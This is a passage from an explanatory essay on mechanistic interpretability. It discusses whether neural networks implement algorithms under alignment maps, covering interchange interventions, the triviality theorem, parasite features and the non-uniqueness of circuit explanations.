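| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The rotation shows that the networks compute the two relations separately, but the relations are spread over overlapping groups of neurons, so a researcher who examined only whole neurons would have concluded otherwise. In the second layer, the best score for the algorithm with both relations fell to 0.67, presumably because the networks had begun to combine the relations.

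The researchers concluded that the difference between such a network and the symbolic algorithm is "one of implementation", as Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted for networks that succeed at structured tasks. Their prediction was right for this small task, at least, and so was Smolensky's suggestion that researchers look for concepts in patterns across units. The algorithm also met one of the classical requirements, because psychologists who study people and animals had stated it without examining the network.

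The scores call for some caution because they come from the same swaps that the search used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. A rotation of 16 units also has 120 adjustable numbers, so the search might be able to force a match. To check this, the researchers applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. In small ones the search couldn't raise the IIA at all, which supports the result for the trained networks. But the IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search can find a partial match to the algorithm when it has enough random structure to choose from.

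Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a part of the network represents. The researchers ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. An algorithm that checks how the two words are related, checks for a negation and combines the results reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. The researchers then learned a second rotation inside the part of the state assigned to the relation between the words. It separated that part into the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. Copying both words also copies their relation, so the swaps had worked even though the network had apparently stored only the words themselves. The same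 test on the network that compares pairs scored 0.51, no better than chance, so that network seems to have computed the relation itself.

### Which translations to allow

On this definition, a trained network can implement an algorithm in the same sense as a calculator. But the definition doesn't settle which translations to allow, and whether a network implements a given algorithm can depend on that. The circuit without a second check implements the algorithm if any one-to-one translation is allowed, but not if only linear translations, such as rotations, are allowed, because B₂ isn't a weighted sum of D₁ and D₂. Similarly, in geometry, it is impossible to divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but possible with a marked ruler. Both statements are objective, but they only make sense once the tools are specified.

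Geometers can choose their tools by convention, but a claim about how a network works needs a reason for the translations it allows. The usual reason for preferring linear translations is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so later layers can easily use information that a linear translation can recover. Geiger and colleagues cite exceptions in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size, so no rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

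They also suggest judging a translation by whether it helps predict what the network will do on new inputs. As evidence they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear translations. In one task, a language model had to classify prices by whether they lay between two numbers, and the researchers changed details such as the currency. The variables helped predict when the model would still answer correctly. This is better evidence than a high IIA on familiar inputs, because the researchers did not use the new inputs to find the variables.

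Distributed alignment search makes such a check especially important. Chalmers's mirroring condition is informative only if the system's causal structure can be identified independently of the algorithm, but the search uses the algorithm's predictions to decide which directions in the network count as parts. When the search allows only a narrow class of translations, it can easily fail, as it did for the identity of the first object, so its successes are meaningful evidence. Successes are weaker evidence when the class is wider, because several incompatible algorithms can then score perfectly on the same network. With no restriction on the translations, every network counts as implementing every algorithm, under mild assumptions.

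## Whether every network implements every algorithm

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before anyone searched a neural network for variables. Putnam argued that almost any object, even a rock, implements every simple algorithm. Shagrir compares this to a similar claim by John Searle, who wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a network from finding that it implements an algorithm, because a wall would implement it too.

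### Putnam's rock

Suppose an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, alternates between two states, A and B. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs Putnam's argument that a rock implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.
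2. Call the set of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Let a mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and let b mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

For a different automaton, we only need to group the states differently.

Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, so he did not rest his case on these groups being unnatural. He relied on his requirement that an implementation also follow the rules in cases that never come up. The rock fails this requirement because a gust of wind at 12:03 might have put it into a state that belongs to neither group. The automaton may also have rules for states C and D, which don't come up on this run, and Putnam's grouping assigns none of the rock's states to them.

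Chalmers then showed that a slightly more complicated object meets this demand. An object implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but a system with a dial and a list of all the inputs it has received implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

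For example, one device outputs 0 for every number. Another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we give the first device a dial and a list of its inputs, it implements the second device's algorithm. The list determines which state the prime tester would have reached by now, so we can label each state of the list accordingly.

Chalmers found this result counterintuitive and blamed it on the kind of automaton involved, whose states have no parts. He therefore also required a separate part for each of an algorithm's variables. The list of inputs has no separate part for, say, the divisor that the prime tester is currently trying.

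Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the claim that over a limited time any open system goes through the states of one particular run of a program, which is weaker than Putnam's claim. Chalmers had already granted that a rock can match a single run. They disagreed about whether it matters what the system would have done in other circumstances. This may be hard to settle for conscious minds, their main concern, but it clearly matters for explaining a neural network, because researchers want to know how the network would respond to other inputs and can find out by running it on them.

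### The theorem

Chalmers's requirement is demanding only if investigators can't choose the parts to suit the algorithm. They can in a neural network, because the alignment map determines what counts as a part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves how much this freedom allows, under five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
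2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would make the network give each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that performs the same task has a one-to-one alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the result the algorithm predicts, so the IIA is 100%.

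The second assumption gives each layer something like Chalmers's list of inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that it almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding in real computers. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. A network that adds counts as adding by every possible method, but it doesn't count as multiplying. In Marr's terms, the test still distinguishes systems at the computational level but not at the algorithmic level.

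To illustrate the proof, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and we want to show that one of its layers stores the carry from the ones column. We give each state of the layer a code and repeat the code in every coordinate. With two coordinates, the state for 27 + 15 might become (2715, 2715) and the state for 21 + 15 (2115, 2115). We then declare that the first coordinate stores the carry, but it does so only in the sense that 2715 identifies the two numbers being added, and anyone who knows those numbers can work out the carry.

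Now we copy the first coordinate from 27 + 15 into the run on 21 + 15, which gives (2715, 2115). No ordinary run produces a mixed pair like this, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Adding by carrying predicts 46, so we choose activations from which the later layers produce 46. A rival algorithm that stores the whole first number in this variable predicts 27 + 15 = 42, so to confirm it we choose activations that produce 42. There are always enough suitable activations, because a small enough change to the activations leaves the answer the same, and there are more real numbers than inputs.

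The map therefore contains the answer to each swap, which its builder must first work out from the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, which means fitting individual cases so closely that the result captures nothing general. The network contributes only a record of its input and the ability to produce each answer. It does not contain the algorithm's steps, just as the circuit without a second check did not contain that check before the experimenter rewired it.

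### What maps can learn in practice

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. One assigned whole units to variables, and another was linear and essentially rotated the activations, as in the original distributed alignment search. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations in complicated ways without losing information. They scored each map on swaps they had not used to train it.

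They first repeated the experiment in which a small network compares the relations in two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that computes both relations dropped sharply in the third layer of the trained network, which would suggest that the two relations are no longer stored separately there. With the reversible map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%, but the most flexible maps reached more than 80% even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about comparing objects.

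One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, although the theorem seems to apply to it as well. A check of 1,280,000 inputs found no two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the information, but some inputs had ended up very close together. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs that differed in their relations were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs that shared them. By the third layer, they were about 45 times as far apart. The reversible map could match the algorithm with over 99% accuracy on a training set of 1,000 swaps, but not on the full set of 1,280,000. It probably lacked the capacity to separate so many nearly identical states.

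Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not even learn the interventions the theorem guarantees. This is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. That failure is informative because training had made the objects' identities hard to recover but left their relations easy to recover.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

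Reversible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it perfectly with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, as all of these do. The alignment is still possible because every answer in the test comes after a swap and so passes through the map. The map can therefore select between the names even though the model doesn't.

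The two small models aligned less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations had become crowded into a few directions, making the information the map needed harder to extract. If so, a high score in these experiments mostly shows that the map can read the names and their order from the activations. It is weak evidence of the model's skill at the task, since training can lower the score of a model that never had that skill.

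### Simpler maps as training proceeds

The results for simpler maps are more encouraging because their scores rise as the model learns. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% from the start, so its score can't be used to detect this learning. Reversible maps with only one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Simpler maps also improved gradually on the small network that compares pairs of objects.

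The maps were no more powerful than before, so something in the network must have changed. The natural explanation is that training arranged the relevant information so that a simple map could extract it and later layers could use it. At the start, the map had to contain most of the algorithm, but by the end the network implemented much of it.

Researchers can use the untrained network as a control by fitting the same kind of map before and after training. Only the difference between the two scores can count as evidence of learned structure, so an eight-layer map that scores 100% both times provides no such evidence.

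But we still can't say how to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide whether a 95% match under a rotation is better evidence than a 100% match under a two-layer map. They note that researchers had the same dispute about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself, and that the dispute was never settled. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

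### When a linear map misleads

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to solve the problem. This restriction does exclude the construction in the proof, which isn't linear, and searches limited to rotations failed to find the algorithm for comparing pairs in small untrained networks.

They start with a thought experiment about English grammar. A verb's form depends on the number of its subject ("the key is", "the keys are") but not on its gender. They imagine a false algorithm in which the verb does depend on gender, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They then add a unit to a language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

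Suppose the new unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another direction in the same layer controls the verb, making it plural when the value along that direction is positive. Both subjects are singular, so let that value be −0.5 for each. The states are then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees describes each state by the sum and difference of its two numbers, up to a constant factor.

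| State | Gender unit | Verb direction | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If we copy only the sum from "the woman" to "the man", the value that controls the verb becomes 0.5 and the model writes "are". The rotation created this connection between gender and the verb, although the swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs into two groups with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

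They prove that an invertible linear map can make such a link whenever the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group and the distance the output direction has to move. Rotations can also do this, under stricter conditions.

Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated all the activations and then applied another linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the experiments made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, without adding any units. This algorithm is implausible because the unmodified model continues "the woman" with a singular verb.

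Addition is more worrying because the false variable is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and many people would expect it to compute a carry. Rotations had failed to find one. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps had the effects the carry algorithm predicts. For example, copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

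To check this variable, the researchers moved the activations to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but it was movement along the other diagonal that changed the answer by ten. For comparison, they examined how verbs in Pythia 1B genuinely depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. Sentences with plural subjects already lay in the part of the plane that produces plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs could also steer the output.

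They then removed the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. When they removed two random coordinates instead, it averaged 99.12% over ten trials. If all digits are equally common, about 45% of such sums have a carry, so a model that had lost track of the carry should have failed on a large share of them. Accuracy fell slightly further than after a typical random removal, so the coordinates may play a small part. The researchers acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing components, so the test isn't conclusive. But they were also able to train maps that linked the carry to a change of some amount other than ten, which no sensible method of addition needs.

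The experiment undermines the inference from successful swaps to the claim that researchers have found a carry variable in Llama. The model may still compute one in a form that these maps miss.

Researchers had already argued about a similar effect. According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions" in 2024, in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. They considered such a swap unfaithful to the model because it relies on a direction that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction, so using one doesn't make a result false. This dispute doesn't apply to parasite features, because both directions can be active in ordinary runs. They are spurious because the model doesn't connect the two.

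It is hard to say exactly when a model connects two directions. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that it doesn't: the directions concern unrelated facts, or moving along one doesn't change the effect of the other. Gender and verb number are unrelated facts in English, but the carry and the tens digit are closely related in any ordinary method of addition. For Llama, then, the answer depends on the shape of the plane and the result of the removal test.

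### Parts that the network uses

These tests suggest restricting the parts instead of the maps. A variable would count only if it corresponds to something the network uses when nobody intervenes. Chalmers's doubt about natural states is less of an obstacle here than it was for the rock, because we only need to decide whether later layers depend on a direction in ordinary runs, not whether the direction is natural in general. We can test for that dependence by removing the direction.

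A removal test exposes the supposed carry in Llama fairly well, but it can mislead in both directions. A network with a backup pathway may keep working after losing a part it normally uses. If a layer stores the whole sum in one place, removing it damages the answer under every proposed algorithm, with or without a carry.

One could also require that a swap leave the network in a state it might reach without intervention. This would exclude the mixed codes in the theorem's proof, which no ordinary run produces. It wouldn't exclude every parasite feature, because a swap can move the activations into a region they normally occupy on other inputs. For example, when a swap makes "the man" take a plural verb, the resulting state may resemble the one for "the men".

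Requiring native parts is therefore reasonable, but no single test can enforce that requirement. If researchers equated "native" with "linear", they would miss any variable that the network stores in some other way. They also couldn't use their results as evidence that networks store variables linearly, because they would have assumed it from the start.

### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion, which fits their minimal account of implementation, but deny that it does much harm. They see its proof as a recipe, perhaps impractical, for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. They compare the theorem to results in control theory on which a system's successful behaviour implies that it has some corresponding internal structure. Those results also do not limit how complicated the correspondence may be.

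On this view, a network easily counts as implementing an algorithm, but a good explanation must also help us predict what the network will do in new cases, including after further training. The map in the theorem's proof gives no such help. It has no entry for a new swap until somebody works out the algorithm's answer and adds it, so the predictions come entirely from the algorithm, not from the network's activations.

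The learned maps are harder to judge, because test examples can be new in different ways. Sutter and colleagues scored the maps on swaps that were not used to train them, and the maps still aligned untrained networks with the algorithms. In a further experiment with the sentences about giving, the map was trained on one set of names and tested on another, and the IIA was low. If the map had captured a general variable for who gives to whom, it should have worked for any names. New examples of the same kind are therefore too easy a test, and the test examples need to differ in something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names.

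Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on what the algorithm has to predict. If it only has to predict the results of further swaps, the map can help to produce those results. If it has to predict what the network does without swaps, the untrained Pythia models and the small trained ones fail the test, because the algorithm predicts the right name and the models don't reliably give it.

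This second question doesn't settle the case of Llama. Because Llama adds almost perfectly by itself, every correct method of addition predicts nearly all its answers, whichever method it uses. Its wrong answers would be more informative. If the model uses the variable researchers identified as the carry, some wrong answers should be off by ten, and the variable should have the wrong value in those runs. If the variable is a parasite feature, which the model doesn't use, it could record the carry correctly even when the answer is wrong.

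## When several algorithms fit the same network

The triviality theorem relies on very flexible alignment maps, but stricter rules don't obviously eliminate non-uniqueness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests stricter rules on networks so small that a computer can check every candidate algorithm. Most candidates fail, so passing is informative, but several incompatible ones still pass.

### Counting explanations of exclusive-or

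Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute it, then looked for explanations in two ways.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND, by choosing a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. A reading of a circuit passed if every gate's value followed correctly from the gates feeding it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 passing readings, or about 45,500 in total.

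They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for exclusive-or and searching for groups of units that could hold each formula's intermediate values. Both formulas reached an IIA of 100%, and the search found 159 different ways to place them in the network.

These tests did rule out many candidate formulas. In another network of the same size, the researchers tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or and found a perfect placement for only four.

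One circuit in that second network had 24 readings, including these two:

¬(¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B))

¬((¬(A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)) → (¬(A ∧ B) → ¬(A ∨ B)))

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and an arrow means "if … then", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In both readings, one unit in the first hidden layer means "not both inputs are 1" and another means "neither input is 1". A unit in the second layer, P, means "if not both, then neither". In the first formula, the output is the opposite of P. The second formula also uses a unit Q, which means "not both, or neither", and its output is 1 when Q is 1 and P is 0.

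| Inputs | Not both | Neither | P | Q | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas disagree only when P and Q are both 0, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, but no input produces that case. A researcher could force both units low and see what the network does, but the test for readings used only ordinary runs. Some of the 45,500 readings may therefore have passed only because the test left out cases that never come up, which Chalmers insisted on including.

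Another of the 24 readings uses the first formula with two units swapped, so that the unit for "not both" now means "neither" and vice versa. This is possible because each unit's activation has three levels. It is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A cut-off between the two lower levels gives "not both", and one between the two upper levels gives "neither". The researchers count the two readings as incompatible because they assign the same steps to different units. But one could also say that each unit records how many inputs are 1, and that both readings simplify this by allowing a unit only two values. So at least some of the non-uniqueness comes from describing the units as logic gates.

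### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the count on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out a good part of the network.

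Spare capacity seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers kept three units in each hidden layer and trained the network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which share their units among many tasks, but they also have far more units.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, so the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, which had three units each. They found 3,209 working circuits there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the earlier layers contain even one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

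### Many circuits, but perhaps fewer algorithms

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was again to complete sentences about who gave something to whom. Their first search found a circuit of 1,158 connections that always ranked the right name higher, even with every other connection set to zero. A second search, with a penalty for reusing connections, found a circuit of 1,289 that did equally well. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. The team also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after banning any one of the three.

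Chen and colleagues conclude that having several mechanisms for one task is part of how such models normally work. It is not clear that their evidence supports this. A circuit that works when the rest of the network is switched off may not be one the model uses when the whole network is running, and a search through some 30,000 connections might combine existing parts into a new mechanism. When they removed only the first circuit, the remaining network chose the right name 46% of the time, about chance, although it still contained more than 90% of the second circuit. So the second circuit wasn't a complete backup. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit.

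Two circuits can also differ without belonging to different algorithms. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three language models questions that required an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the simpler question about the intermediate step. This usually changed the model's answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions where replacing all 12 activations changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

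The separate subsets of neurons may belong to one mechanism, because the neurons' effects were close to additive. If a model sums many small contributions and picks the answer with the highest total, different small groups of neurons can each change the answer, and one algorithm would cover them all. This would also explain why Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident, though this comparison was exploratory.

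*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests more directly whether different circuits compute differently. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. Some circuits came from runs with common tokens and others from runs with rare ones, and their connections differed. But connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and internal states from the two kinds of run were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models. The researchers suggest that a circuit search samples from a family of interchangeable circuits.

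Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for GPT-2. Mahale varied the settings of the circuit search, using only settings from published work, and obtained 7,561 circuits. Half of all pairs shared 4% of their connections or less, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. If these results hold, the circuits can't all be samples of one mechanism. But more than half of them came from a selection rule that rejected only 13 circuits out of 3,960, so many may have been poor circuits, which is a different problem from having several good ones.

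Sometimes only one candidate fits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied five models with GPT-2's architecture that differed only in their random starting values. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose state, when copied from another input, reliably carried over that input's answer. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 heads passed. The size of the set depends partly on the threshold for passing, since a stricter one raised it to three heads in some of the models. The paper also shows how to establish claims such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer", which an experiment can confirm even when several sets qualify.

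### Would a designer remove the problem?

If an engineer had chosen the same weights by hand with the first formula in mind, all the same algorithms would still fit the exclusive-or network, because the tests use only activations and outputs. The first formula would explain how the weights were chosen, but it would not necessarily describe the network's mechanism better than the other algorithms do.

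Networks built from known programs show how the two can differ. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. One example program sorts a list of numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there. The compiled network has one dimension for each possible place and records a number's place by switching on the matching dimension.

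The team then used gradient descent to compress the network's internal state into fewer dimensions, penalizing departures from the original state at any layer. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It seemed to store each place as a single number on a scale. By Marr's standard this is a change of algorithm, since the algorithmic level includes the choice of representation, although the network apparently still counted and then moved. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though it was derived from the original program.

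Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to implant programs in networks more reliably. They trained 86 small transformers, each to implement a known program, and penalised a network whenever swapping the state of one of its designated parts gave a different output from the same swap in the program. Parts with no role in the program could still contribute to the output, so the researchers also penalised any change in the output when they swapped the state of one of those parts.

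The 16 main networks passed both tests perfectly. Setting the other parts to their average values had no effect either, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues say their planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A part that always outputs the same value carries no information about the input, yet later layers may depend on that value. Whether such a part belongs to the algorithm depends on how finely the algorithm is described, and we can't settle that from the designers' program.

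Researchers use such networks to score methods for finding circuits. Chen and colleagues object that this scoring assumes a single right answer. A method that found a second, equally good circuit would score lower.

Planted programs are better suited to testing whether a measure can recognise false explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems with an accepted high-level explanation, including a gas, a Tracr transformer and the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. They deliberately corrupted the explanations and tested which of more than thirty measures detected this. Measures were reliable only if they were based on interventions and also disturbed the parts that the explanation left out. IIA, which checks the output but not the intermediate steps or the omitted parts, caught two of six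 specially designed failures. A new measure that checks both the intermediate steps and the omitted parts caught all six.

About 30 interventions were usually enough, but an explanation that is wrong only on rare inputs takes more tests to catch. For example, the adding network gets four sums in 10,000 wrong, so a researcher would need about 7,500 random trials for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors.

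So interventions can expose a false explanation without help from a designer. But each false explanation in this study conflicted with its system somewhere. Two rival explanations that agree with the system everywhere would both pass, and Méloux and colleagues concede that their measure doesn't rule out contrived maps. A planted program has a special status in the mechanism only to the extent that its rivals fail some test it passes.

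### Comparing networks without stating their algorithms

Even if we can't settle on one algorithm for a network, we may still be able to tell whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test doesn't require stating either interpretation.

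1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the behaviour, so that the variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal states into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat this many times with new variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If their own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

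To try the test on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 networks to follow each program, using a technique from *InterpBench*. Pairs trained on the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar the programs were.

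They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about giving. Models of different sizes scored 0.73 on average within one family and 0.92 within the other, while models from different families scored 0.13. Earlier work had also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If the similarity within families holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one in the same family.

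The approach makes good use of non-uniqueness. Two networks can have exactly the same set of acceptable readings, and that is a fact about them even if no reading in the set is better than the rest. But the approach still depends on some choices. Sun and Toneva show that the definition breaks down unless someone first fixes a level of abstraction. They made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by altering parts outside the circuits that earlier researchers had reported. Other circuits might have served equally well and led to different variants. The similarity measure is also linear, so it could miss nonlinear similarities.

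### Replies to non-uniqueness

Perhaps uniqueness doesn't matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. An engineer who only wants to turn "Scar" into "Simba" can use any small set of neurons that works. But on this view, an explanation's success no longer supports the claim that the network had the reported structure before anybody looked, since two incompatible explanations can be equally useful. They may also stop being equally useful when the network is tested in new ways. The two formulas for exclusive-or predict the same outputs until something pushes both P and Q to 0, and after that at most one of them is right. Differences like this give the pragmatist a reason to keep experimenting too.

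Simplicity might be a reason to prefer the first formula to the second, which is longer and needs an extra unit. It gives no reason to choose between the two readings that use the first formula with the units swapped, because they are equally simple. The researchers doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to dismiss an explanation, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one. Chen's circuit with three connections also had alternatives.

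One could instead train networks to be sparse, with most weights at zero, in the hope that this leaves room for only one circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that sparse models still used different circuits for different prompt templates within the same task. As the number of nonzero weights fell, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, to a comparable extent.

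A researcher who picks the simplest algorithm that fits a network needs a reason to think the network computes that way. Training may favour algorithms with short descriptions to some degree. Without evidence that it did so in this network, simplicity is a sensible rule for deciding what to report, but the researcher is still the one choosing the algorithm.

Physics also has rival formulations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions from different underlying quantities. For a pendulum, one uses position and velocity and the other uses position and momentum. This is the most hopeful comparison for anyone who thinks that interpretability makes discoveries, because physicists can convert one version into the other in ordinary cases and treat what stays the same as the content of the theory.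 Similarly, researchers can recover "not both" and "neither" from a single unit with three levels, which existed before anyone chose a cut-off. But this reply works only for rivals that researchers can convert into each other. They can't do this with the two formulas for exclusive-or, which differ on what would happen if P and Q were both 0.

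## Algorithms reported in networks that learned to add

Addition is a good test of whether interpretability researchers discover algorithms or partly construct them. Mathematicians understand the task completely, and engineers don't specify how the network should do it. Several teams have analysed the same kinds of small network, in one case the same weights, so we can compare their accounts.

### Adding angles

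According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the network that adds modulo 113 places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The reported method has four steps.

1. Turn each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the angle as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b into those of the summed angle, using the rule cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
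3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with a frequency of 1, one step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. Each possible answer scores the cosine of its angle from that position, so 2 scores cos 0 = 1. The answers 1 and 3, one step away, score about 0.62. The answers 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

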